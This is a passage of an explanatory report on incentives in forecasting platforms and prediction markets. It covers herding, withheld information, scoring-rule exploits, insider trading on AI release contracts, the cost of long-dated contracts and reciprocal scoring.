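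It may also be worth paying people to forecast on questions where nobody has established how good bots are. Alexander puts conditional questions first among these, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. Good Judgment expects people to keep an advantage where data is sparse and conditions are changing, and many long-range questions about AI fit that description. But the Cup's $5,000 goes to questions that settle within about four months. A funder that wants human judgement about AI in the 2030s has to attract people to questions where no accuracy prize can be awarded for years.

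## Do forecasters copy the crowd and withhold what they know?

A crowd forecast is useful because the forecasters know different things and make different mistakes. It is less useful if they copy one another or withhold what they know, and a platform's rewards can encourage both.

Herding means moving a forecast towards other people's and giving too little weight to one's own information. It is easy to confuse with sensible learning. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and then finds that 50 good forecasters give it 60% has probably missed something and should raise their forecast. Forecasts can also converge without any copying. If a company releases a surprisingly capable AI model, a hundred people may raise the same probability because they all read the same news.

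*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had to separate these explanations to test whether AI models had influenced Metaculus's crowd forecasts. The study covered 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd moved slightly towards the answers that AI models gave, but it also moved towards what eventually happened. After Spiro accounted for the movement towards the actual outcomes, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so some forecasters may still have followed the models.

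Copying AI models would matter because the models make similar mistakes. On 568 questions, the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a typical crowd. Averaging three forecasts cuts the variance of the error by two-thirds if their errors are unrelated, but by only about 15% if the correlation is 0.77. The models that Spiro tested were much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, so good forecasters had little reason to copy them. Good forecasters have more reason to copy the best bots now, because those bots roughly match professional forecasters on short questions.

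### Why copying can pay

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe again put 90%, 60% and 30% on an event. Dan knows nothing about it and copies their average, 60%. The platform gives him his own Brier score minus the average Brier score of the other three, so a negative result is good.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average of the three | Dan | Dan's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
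| No | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 |

Dan does better than the average by 0.06 whatever happens, while he would have scored zero by not forecasting. Sempere and Lawsen proved that under this kind of rule, copying the average is never worse than abstaining. To see why, let x be the outcome, let pᵢ be each of the other forecasts, and let m be their average. Then

average of (pᵢ − x)² = (m − x)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

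The left side is the others' average Brier score, and (m − x)² is the copier's score. The copier therefore beats that average by the last term, which measures how spread out the forecasts are, so copying gives the largest advantage on questions where people disagree most. In the example, the last term is (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3, or 0.06.

Copying the crowd earns points under some relative scores but not others. BenRoesch, the Cultivate Labs developer quoted earlier, says that copying the crowd on the company's platforms gives the same result as not forecasting. Good Judgment Open compares people with the median score, which in this example is Ben's, so Dan would get zero. Metaculus's Peer score compares people with an average, and Dan's 60% would earn +9.6 if the event happened and +27.6 if it didn't. Metaculus shows its users a median, and copying a median gains points on average, though it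 can lose points on some questions.

When Metaculus still ranked people by points, Sempere and Lawsen reported that one of them, who was among its top 50 forecasters, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten had been less accurate per question than the crowd. Copiers add no information to the crowd forecast, and they can make it respond more slowly to news if they don't update. If half the forecasts in a simple average are old copies, the average moves only half as far as it should when news arrives. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight.

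A forecaster with a bad score can still improve the crowd forecast. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* gives the example of someone who thinks a crowd forecast of 90% is much too high and enters 5%. The 5% may be a poor forecast, but it helps if it moves the crowd forecast in the right direction. The post measures each person's contribution by recalculating the crowd forecast without them.

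### The bot that would have won

Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot copying the crowd forecast would have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. The tournament scored each forecast against the crowd's median, so the bot would have scored zero on every question. But the old prize formula was based on e to the power of the score, so a score of zero still earned a share of the pool as long as the bot had a forecast standing. Ten people each running the bot would together have taken about 64% of the money.

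Metaculus responded in November 2021 by hiding the crowd forecast at the start of tournament questions and counting only that hidden period towards coverage. In its example with a $1,000 prize pool, the bot wins $68 if every day counts towards coverage and nothing if only the hidden days count. A smarter bot could enter 50% during the hidden period and copy the crowd afterwards. Using data from two tournaments, Metaculus estimated that hiding the crowd forecast for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would put this smarter bot in the bottom half of the ranking, with very little prize money.

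People can still gain by copying the crowd forecast after it appears, because Metaculus normally averages Peer scores over the whole time a question is open. A spot score avoids this if the platform takes it at the moment the crowd forecast is revealed, because nobody has had a chance to copy it yet.

Hiding the crowd forecast from forecasters also hides it from the public. Metaculus wrote that it could hide the forecast for the whole question if it only wanted to reward accuracy, but it also wants to give its partners and the public good forecasts. Hiding the forecast for the first quarter of a four-month question delays it by a month. On a ten-year question about AI, the same fraction would delay it by two and a half years, so a platform would have to hide it for a much shorter period and accept more copying.

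### What happens when forecasters can't see each other

When forecasters learn from others, each can become more accurate while the crowd becomes less accurate. Suppose a company's earnings turn out to be 100 cents per share. One analyst has already forecast 90, and a second analyst's own research points to 104. If the second analyst sees the first forecast and considers it equally reliable, it is sensible to forecast the average, 97. This reduces the second analyst's error from 4 cents to 3, but it moves the average of the two forecasts from 97 to 93.5, increasing the crowd's error from 3 cents to 6.5.

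| | Second analyst can't see the first forecast | Second analyst can see it |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 90 | 90 |
| Second forecast | 104 | 97 |
| Second analyst's error | 4 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 97 | 93.5 |
| Error of the average | 3 | 6.5 |

The second analyst got closer to the truth, but the first analyst's mistake now affects both forecasts and no longer cancels out.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that forecasters copy the crowd and withhold what they know on Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. They studied 2,147 earnings announcements and recorded which users had looked at the page showing other people's forecasts. Users who looked were more accurate individually, but the average forecast of those who hadn't looked was more accurate than the average of those who had 59% of the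 time.

People who don't look at others' forecasts may know more, so the researchers ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. They hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users and matched each of these "blind" forecasts with one that another user made within 24 hours with everything visible. Everyone could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Individual blind forecasts were about 0.2 cents less accurate than the matched forecasts, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the matched ones for 62 of 103 announcements. If the two averages were equally good, the blind average would be more accurate for at least 62 announcements only about 2% of the time.

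In the pilot, which covered 13 of these announcements, users could revise their blind forecasts as soon as they saw other users' forecasts. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten announcements, less accurate for two, and tied for one. Since the same people made both sets of forecasts, differences in skill can't explain this.

Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone at first, starting in November 2015. For the same companies and the same quarters of the year, its average forecast beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% in the year after the switch. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because something else may also have changed.

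Da and Huang also found that the crowd tended to follow the users whom others looked at most, even though those users were no more accurate than anyone else. A famous forecaster's mistaken date for an AI milestone could persist in a crowd forecast in the same way.

A forecasting platform could copy the Estimize experiment by asking each person for a first forecast before showing them the crowd's. The public could then see the crowd forecast from the start, which would suit long questions about AI better than hiding it from everyone for a period. Some people would enter a careless first number just to see the crowd forecast, so the platform would need to score first forecasts as well as later ones.

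Laboratory experiments have given less consistent results. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland. The students, in groups of 12, answered each question five times. The researchers paid them for accurate estimates, so they gained nothing by agreeing with the others or beating them. When students could see other people's estimates, the estimates converged and the students became more confident, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate.

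This result surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work on the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers or arguments, and answer again. People who saw these summaries were more accurate than people who didn't. Becker and Brackbill found that social influence reliably improved a group's estimates in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else.

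*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to explain the disagreement. If a few first guesses were extremely high, groups did better when some members had more influence than others, because the extreme guesses then distorted the average less. Otherwise, groups did better when influence was more equal. Metaculus already limits the effect of extreme guesses by using the median, so it probably has less to gain from letting people influence one another. But these experiments used questions with known answers, and forecasters who return to a question for months have more to learn from one another than students in a single session.

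### Reputation can pull either way

Professionals may keep their forecasts close to their colleagues' to protect their careers. An analyst may lose clients for being wrong alone, but can say that nobody saw it coming if everyone else was wrong too. *Experts' earning forecasts* gives career motives as one explanation for why stock analysts' forecasts differ from one another far less than they differ from actual earnings. For large US companies, the typical error is about ten times the typical disagreement. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) describes a similar pattern over 17 years in several markets.

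One unexpected event could make every analyst wrong in the same direction without any copying, so this isn't proof of herding. But experienced and younger analysts also behave differently, which is easier to explain by their careers than by shared news.

Other professionals benefit from standing out. About 10% of analysts moved away from the consensus, and share prices tend to react more strongly to unusual forecasts, which gives analysts who want attention a reason to make them. Da and Huang found a hint of this on Estimize, where, for a small set of announcements with fewer than 15 forecasters, the forecasts of people who could see the others' forecasts sometimes varied more than those of people who couldn't. Bold analysts may not just be seeking attention, however. *Experts' earning forecasts* notes that their forecasts have tended to be better, perhaps because people who know more are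 more willing to disagree.

### Keeping information back

Forecasters who rank above others because they know more have a reason to keep that knowledge to themselves. In the earlier example, Ana's 90% forecast gives her a Peer score of +75 if the event happens. Suppose she explains her evidence and Chloe raises her forecast from 30% to 60%. The average of the three forecasts improves from 60% to 70%, but Ana's score falls to about +41.

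In 2021, the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast on, with a median of 9%. Only one commented on more than 21%. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten forecaster who had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that "it's better for me not to share". They also report that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments.

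The admission is direct evidence, but it comes from one person. The rates could also be low simply because writing a good comment takes time. A better test would compare the same people's comments on similar questions with and without prizes.

The organisers of Metaculus's AI progress tournament could require three comments from each participant, but someone competing for part of the prize pool could post three obvious remarks and keep their best evidence to themselves. Withheld reasoning is a particular problem for AI questions that resolve far in the future, because readers can't yet check the forecasts and have little except the reasoning to judge them by.

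Sempere and Lawsen think forecasters who share information freely may gradually fall in the rankings or start sharing only with one another. They say Metaculus and Good Judgment Open have healthy communities that disapprove of pursuing accuracy in ways that hurt others. These norms may be harder to keep up as prizes grow and fewer forecasters know one another.

### False information and false accounts

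Fake polls have misled traders on PredictIt. In July 2017, an organisation called Delphi Analytica released a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents the next day, before recovering to 70. The organisation denied that it was created to move the market, and a political scientist who studied the case thought its main motive was probably notoriety. Another fake pollster, CSP Polling, released figures for several elections that year.

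Users can post misleading comments on forecasting platforms, but Sempere and Lawsen did not consider this an urgent problem. Other users can reply and point out a weak argument. BenRoesch adds that on his company's platforms everyone can see each person's probability, so others can notice when someone argues for one answer but forecasts another. To be convincing, that person would have to enter a false forecast and risk a bad score, at least until they changed it.

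Entering bad forecasts from fake accounts is also only a possibility so far, but it could be very effective under the Peer score. If Ben secretly opens two more accounts and enters 1% from one and 99% from the other, one of them will score terribly whatever happens.

| Ben's Peer score | If Yes | If No |
|---|---|---|
| Without false accounts | +14 | +41 |
| With two false accounts | +97 | +90 |

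The crowd's median stays at 60%, so nobody would notice the scheme from the crowd forecast. Ana and Chloe also gain from the bad forecasts, so the scheme works best on questions that few of Ben's rivals answer. It would fail on Good Judgment Open because two opposite forecasts leave the median score there unchanged.

### Rewarding people for sharing

If a platform pays a team according to the accuracy of its joint forecast, each member gains by telling the others what they know. The best evidence for any of these remedies is that teams improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. But competing teams still have a reason to withhold information from each other, and members who see one another's forecasts too early may start to make the same mistakes.

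Sempere and Lawsen propose paying each person for both their own accuracy and the crowd's. Ana would then lose nothing by helping Chloe, and would earn more if the crowd improved. The organisers have to pay for the scores directly, because using them to divide a fixed prize pool would make Ana compete with Chloe again. Without a fixed pool, a funder can't know the total cost in advance, which makes the method hard to get funded.

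The Metaculus Cup's $2,500 bonus for beating a guest forecaster avoids this problem, but it gives forecasters little reason to share what they know. Someone who expected a tenth of the pool would gain $250 if the crowd won, so a comment that raised the crowd's chance of winning by one percentage point would be worth $2.50 to its author.

Platforms can also pay for comments. Upvotes are an easy way to choose the best ones, but if upvotes earn money, competitors have a reason not to give them. Judges avoid that problem, though they may reward persuasive comments from people whose forecasts are poor. Sempere and Lawsen planned to test a bonus that multiplies a person's score on a question if judges find their comment useful, so that a persuasive comment with a poor forecast earns nothing. They also suggested having some people gather information and others forecast from it. The forecasters could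 then reward researchers for useful information without helping a rival.

Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and the RAND Forecasting Initiative have all paid for comments or written reasons. None of them appears to have tested whether the payments led people to share information they would otherwise have withheld, or whether the forecasts improved as a result. The Delphi experiments give some reason to think that sharing comments could help, because people became more accurate both after reading arguments and after seeing statistics. A platform could therefore show comments while hiding the crowd forecast, so that people learn from one another's evidence before they have a number to copy.

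## What do prediction markets reward on questions about AI?

People on a prediction market trade at the current price rather than having to state a probability, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by moving it. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 60 cents, a trader who believes the event has an 80% chance expects to make 20 cents on each contract. Buying uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price, and the trader has a reason to keep buying until it reaches about 80 cents. A trader who is cautious or short of money will stop sooner.

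Traders who spot a wrong price can earn a high return when the answer comes soon. Kalshi has a contract on which company's model will lead the coding ranking of LiveBench, a set of tests for AI models, on the morning of 31 December 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the contract on Anthropic cost nearly 60 cents in August, while a panel of eight experts gave the company a median chance of 35%. If the panel was right, a No contract on Anthropic, which cost about 40 cents, was worth 65 cents, an expected return of about 60% in four months.

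The trader has to predict the ranking, though, not which company has the best AI. Seven of the eight panellists thought the race depended most on whether OpenAI would add a model under its Codex brand to the GPT-5.6 series. The panel gave a 9.5% chance that a company without its own contract would come first, in which case all nine contracts pay nothing. According to Accrue, a site that lists market data, a Polymarket contract on the best AI model broke ties alphabetically, so Google would have beaten xAI in a tie.

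### Which AI questions attract money

Most of the trading is on product releases and on which company will lead a ranking at the end of the month. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that in mid-October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model on 31 October and Anthropic 23%. *When Will We Reach AGI* (Drew) reported that bets on one OpenAI release reached nearly $10 million. The table gives trading volumes for four Polymarket questions, including one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks.

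| Question | Listed closing date | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has the best AI model at the end of January 2026? | 31 January 2026 | $29.0 million in total |
| Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June 2026? | 30 June 2026 | $1.82 million by June |
| What will Anthropic be worth when it goes public? | 31 December 2027 | $319,000 by early November 2026 |
| Will OpenAI announce that it has created AGI? | 31 December 2026 | $78,000 by June 2026 |

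The AGI figure comes from Struct, another data site, which counted 504 traders on the question. The valuation figure comes from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*

Trading volume is only a rough guide to how much thought goes into a price, because it counts every trade. About $7.5 million of the January total was traded on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that finished with no chance of winning.

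The same ranking question attracts much less money when it resolves later. In late July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed a volume of $1,400 for Google and $194 for OpenAI, apparently for a single day. It also showed two unnamed companies at 50 cents each, with no trading. Those two prices were placeholders, but a reader could easily mistake them for probabilities.

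Manifold has carried longer questions, such as the FrontierMath one with its deadline of 2028, but its traders tie up only play money.

### The cost of waiting

Buying a contract ties up money until the answer arrives or the trader sells. Suppose an event has a probability q of happening, the answer comes in T years, and money earns interest at a rate r elsewhere. Then

Value of a Yes contract today = q / (1 + r)^T

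Value of a No contract today = (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

Suppose an event ten years away has a 90% chance of happening and the interest rate is 5%. A dollar in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, so the Yes contract is worth 55 cents and the No contract 6 cents. Traders who hold to the end don't gain by buying Yes above 55 cents or No above 6 cents. Buying No at 6 cents is the same as selling Yes at 94 cents, because one Yes and one No together always pay $1, so these traders don't gain by selling Yes below 94 cents either. The price can therefore be anywhere between 55 and 94 cents, even if every trader knows the true probability is 90%.

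This band's width is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T, whatever the probability. The table shows how it grows for an event with a 90% chance.

| Time until the answer | Nobody gains by correcting a Yes price between | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89.6 and 90.0 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 1 year | 85.7 and 90.5 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 5 years | 70.5 and 92.2 cents | 21.6 cents |
| 10 years | 55.3 and 93.9 cents | 38.6 cents |

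The same problem makes the price hard to interpret. If a ten-year contract costs 60 cents, the traders could all believe the probability is 35%, or all believe it is 98%, and no one would have a reason to trade in either case.

A trader can sell before the question resolves, but makes a profit only if other traders have raised the contract's price. The wait can also end before the listed date, because many AI questions can resolve Yes early but not No. If the event in the example could happen only at the five-year mark, the Yes contract would be worth 71 cents instead of 55, the No contract would still be worth 6, and the band would run from 71 to 94 cents.

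### Interest on positions

Exchanges can shrink the band by paying interest on the contracts people hold. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions to eligible US customers who keep an average of at least $250 in their accounts. When it introduced interest at 4.05% in October 2024, Kalshi told customers that they no longer had to choose between earning interest at a bank and making a trade. The brokerage Interactive Brokers pays 3.13% on the market value of its forecast contracts. In March 2026, Polymarket paid 4%, but only on 13 political and geopolitical questions, none of which was about AI.

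If a trader could earn 5% elsewhere and Kalshi pays 3.5%, waiting costs about 1.5% a year. That makes the band much narrower for the ten-year event with a 90% chance.

| Interest on the position | Nobody gains by correcting a Yes price between | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 and 94 cents | 39 cents |
| 3.13% | 75 and 92 cents | 16 cents |
| 3.5% | 78 and 91 cents | 13 cents |
| 4% | 82 and 91 cents | 9 cents |

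These figures are approximate because the interest depends on the contract's price along the way. In theory, Kalshi's rate removes about two-thirds of the band. But Kalshi can change the rate at any time and has already lowered it from 4.05%, so traders can't count on it for ten years. Traders may also want more than 5%, since the contract is risky and they may have better uses for the money. For someone who expects 10% elsewhere, the band runs from 49 to 95 cents even with Kalshi's interest.

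### Fees and unlikely events

Fees matter more on short questions than on long ones, because a trader pays them once however long the wait. Polymarket charges the person who accepts a standing offer, and charges nothing to the person who posted it. For technology questions, where C is the number of contracts and p the price,

Fee = C × 0.05 × p × (1 − p)

The fee on 100 contracts is $1.25 at a price of 50 cents and 45 cents at a price of 90 cents. For the event with a 90% chance and an answer one month away, the fee widens the band from 0.4 cents to about 1.3 cents, which is still very accurate. In an earlier filing with its regulator, Kalshi gave the same formula with 0.07 in place of 0.05. The problem was much worse on PredictIt. *Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems* argues that PredictIt's large fees and limits on each person's stake meant that wrong prices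 were often not worth correcting.

Traders have little incentive to correct a very low probability that is slightly too high, even when the contract resolves within a year. Suppose a contract on some AI event costs 3 cents, and a trader believes the chance is only 1%. With $1,000, the trader can buy 1,031 No contracts at 97 cents, for an expected profit of about $21. Over a year, the same money would earn $50 in a savings account at 5%. Kalshi would pay about $35 in interest on the position, but after fees of about $2 the trader would end up less than $4 ahead of the savings account on average, with a 1% chance of losing the whole $1,000.

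A trader who buys a 1-cent contract on an event with a 3% chance will, on average, triple their money. Betting against a contract that is slightly overpriced offers a much smaller return, so prices that are slightly too high on unlikely AI events should last longer than prices that are slightly too low.

### Trading on inside knowledge

Employees who know when an AI model will be released are best placed to profit from a contract on its release date. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. The profits don't prove that the account owners worked at OpenAI, since they may have followed public rumours, and reporters are more likely to notice accounts that win.

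In a larger case, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, according to Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*. Analysts flagged 77 suspicious positions going back to March 2023. A burst of large bets from accounts with no history is harder to attribute to luck than four small wins, but it is still circumstantial evidence.

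OpenAI has confirmed that it fired an employee who had used confidential company information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Its policies forbid staff to use confidential information for personal gain, and The Information found that other companies were also extending their share-trading rules to prediction markets.

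Polymarket and Kalshi have changed their position on insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that both exchanges had courted people with inside information, arguing that these people's bets were a useful "signal". By June 2026, ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) described a race to curb such trading. In August, Hong's *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (2026) reported that Kalshi was trying to prove that it polices its markets. In Stephanie's *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (2026), Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders.

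Kalshi has caught at least one trader whose bets were suspiciously successful. Fortune (2026) reported that the user had traded about $4,000 on contracts about the YouTube star MrBeast, with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi found that he worked for MrBeast's company, which then fired him. Identifying a Polymarket trader can be harder because, although the trades are public, the accounts don't carry their owners' names.

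In the US, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates exchanges such as Kalshi. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that federal commodities law covers the contracts on these exchanges. The law firm Katten cites an April 2026 case in which the commission accused a US service member of insider trading in contracts related to Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela.

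### Do insiders make prices better?

The argument for allowing insiders to trade is that their trades move the price towards the truth. Anyone who watched the price of the GPT-5.2 contract could have learned something about the release date without knowing anybody at OpenAI. A market that keeps out the best-informed people will usually have a less accurate price on the day.

The argument against letting insiders trade is that they drive other people away. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company will release a model this week, and a dealer offers to buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if it does. One customer in ten works at the company and knows the answer, while the others buy or sell at random. If the release is coming, 55 of every 100 customers will buy. If it isn't, only 45 will. So when someone buys, the chance of a release is 55%, and the dealer has to charge 55 cents to break even.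 By the same reasoning, the dealer can pay a seller only 45 cents. An outsider whose research points to 53% can't expect to profit at either price, so they have no reason to do the research next time.

This could reduce accuracy in the long run, since markets with more bettors are more accurate (Asterisk, 2026). Insiders may also be able to change the outcome. An employee who has bet heavily on a Thursday release has a reason to rush the safety tests. *Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems* lists the general problem of people making a prediction and then making it come true.

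The known cases can't settle the argument because they show how much the traders made, not how much earlier the price became accurate. The public benefit was probably small anyway, since learning a product's release date two days early helps few people apart from other traders. Knowing what AI company employees expect their systems to do in five years would be far more useful, but betting on that would tie up their money for five years.

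### Buying a price

Some people may trade to influence what others believe. Someone who wants the public to think that powerful AI is close could buy Yes contracts at a loss, and news reports might then quote the higher price as a forecast. This is expensive in a busy market, because anyone who disagrees can profit by selling to the manipulator.

Spreading false information is cheaper. After the fake Kid Rock poll, the price of Senator Stabenow's contract had recovered only about half of its fall by the end of the next day. Sempere and Lawsen quote an account of how a poll's creators can profit by betting against the price move they expect to cause. They also cite a law review article arguing that traders must act quickly to benefit from a new poll, which leaves little time to check it. CSP Polling, the other fake pollster, kept releasing polls after journalists exposed it. A forged leaderboard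 or a false leak about a release date could mislead traders in AI contracts in the same way.

Experiments have produced mixed evidence on how long distorted prices last. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some traders in a laboratory market to push the price up, and found that the other traders allowed for this, so prices were no less accurate. Rhode and Strumpf made random trades in a real-money market on the 2000 US presidential election, and prices soon returned close to their earlier levels. But Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, moved the prices of 817 Manifold markets at random and found that the effect had partly faded but was still detectable 60 days later. Markets with more traders and more volume were harder to manipulate.

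A monthly market on Google versus Anthropic is hard to manipulate because it draws millions of dollars in trades. The market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI had only about $9,000 in liquidity (the money available to trade against) in June 2026, so a few thousand dollars could probably have moved its price. Markets on distant questions are even easier to manipulate. If someone pushed the price of a ten-year contract from 90 cents down to 60, and the contract paid no interest, a trader who pushed it back up would earn less than a savings account pays.

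## How can a forecast be rewarded before its answer is known?

A trader with a ten-year contract can try to sell it early, but a forecaster who wants an accuracy prize has to wait for the question to resolve. The wait removes most of the prize's value. Suppose a platform promises $100 in fourteen years, the horizon of Metaculus's Millennium Prize question when it opened. At 5% interest, the promise is worth about $50 today. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the platform closes or the forecaster leaves, the value falls to about $12.

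The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, and the Foretell forecaster yagudin didn't expect to care about points that were years away.

If the payment comes on a fixed date whatever the answer, a delay reduces the present value of every possible payment by the same proportion, so the honest report is still the best one. But the delay discourages work. If an afternoon of research would add $20 to a forecaster's expected winnings in fourteen years, by the same calculation it adds about $2.30 today.

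People also learn nothing from a distant question until it resolves. Someone who forecasts in 2026 that AI will reach a milestone by 2040 may use the same faulty method on every long-range question until then. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls quick feedback on accuracy a prerequisite for learning.

### When nobody can collect

A delayed reward does distort forecasts if people can collect it after only one of the possible answers. Suppose a platform asks whether AI will cause human extinction by 2050, and pays $100 × (1 − Brier score). If extinction happens, nobody gets paid. For a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p,

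Expected payment = (1 − q) × $100 × (1 − p²)

The expected payment is highest when the reported probability, p, is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. For example, someone who puts the risk at 30% expects $70 from reporting 0% and $63.70 from reporting 30%.

The distortion is smaller if a reward would still be worth something after the catastrophe. Let s be its value then, as a share of its value otherwise. The best report is

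p = qs / (qs + 1 − q)

| Value of a reward after the catastrophe (s) | Best report for someone who believes 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 0% | 0% |

If an event killed a tenth of humanity but left everything else intact, a forecaster would have a 90% chance of surviving to collect a reward, so the prospect of dying would distort their forecast only slightly. The distortion would be severe only if the event killed nearly everyone or also destroyed the platform or the money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters on its LEAP panel think a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050. LEAP pays panellists the same fee for each survey whatever they answer, so those who report a high risk give up at most a prize for accuracy far in the future.

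Two people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can avoid the problem by having the sceptic pay first. Suppose the sceptic gives the other person $100 now and gets back $300 in ten years if civilisation survives. At 5% interest, the $100 grows to $163, so taking it is a good deal for anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 46%. The sceptic has to trust the other person to repay, which makes such bets hard to offer to thousands of strangers.

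### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. In the version that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend, it works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two separate teams.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team.
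3. The organiser pays larger prizes to people whose predictions are closer to that median, using the squared distance.

The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2100 or human extinction. The method relies on forecasters expecting the other team to look for the truth. If they do, their best prediction of that team's answer is their own best estimate.

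But people can also agree on an answer without looking for the truth. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can enter 0 with almost no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three enter the same number, and nothing otherwise.

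Each of the three numbers is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone enters it, nobody gains by switching. For example, if Bob and Charlie enter 0, Anna wins nothing by entering the 500 million that she worked hard to find. The organiser can't tell that anything has gone wrong, because he ran the exercise to find the best answer and doesn't already know it.

Karger and colleagues rule out the two lazier equilibria with these assumptions:

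- Anna always does the serious modelling.
- Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will do it, though they needn't know who.
- The prize is large enough to be worth the effort.
- Anyone who does the modelling expects other people who do it to reach the same answer.

Bob and Charlie can then win only by matching Anna, so all three enter 500 million.

The assumption that careful people will reach the same answer is hard to accept for questions about AI. In 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave this more than an 81% chance and another quarter less than 30%. When people disagree, forecasters can still predict the median, but many will have to report something other than their own opinion.

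Forecasters may also leave out evidence that the other team hasn't seen. Suppose someone finds a useful article in a little-known language and thinks each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. If the team has 50 members, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the finder can safely use it. But if the evidence is an unpublished result from inside an AI company, perhaps nobody on the other team could find it. An employee who wants the prize would then do better to ignore the result, even though it may be the best evidence.

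Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number in advance. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams' membership secret or comparing each person with several teams. They also suggest having outside judges reward good written reasoning, to discourage laziness.

### A randomised test

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring and with no reward for accuracy. They recruited people online and asked them for ten forecasts about 30 June, on subjects such as COVID-19 deaths, the weather and oil prices. They excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284 participants.

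Participants each received $5 and were randomly assigned to groups that offered different ways to win more. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the true values won $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of 17 superforecasters. In the unrewarded group, five people won $100 each by lottery, and the researchers told the group that their forecasts would not be scored.

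| Group | People | Median error of central forecasts | Median error of full distributions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Unrewarded | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Errors are scaled so that the unrewarded group's average is zero and its standard deviation is one, and lower is better. The medians are all below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised the average.

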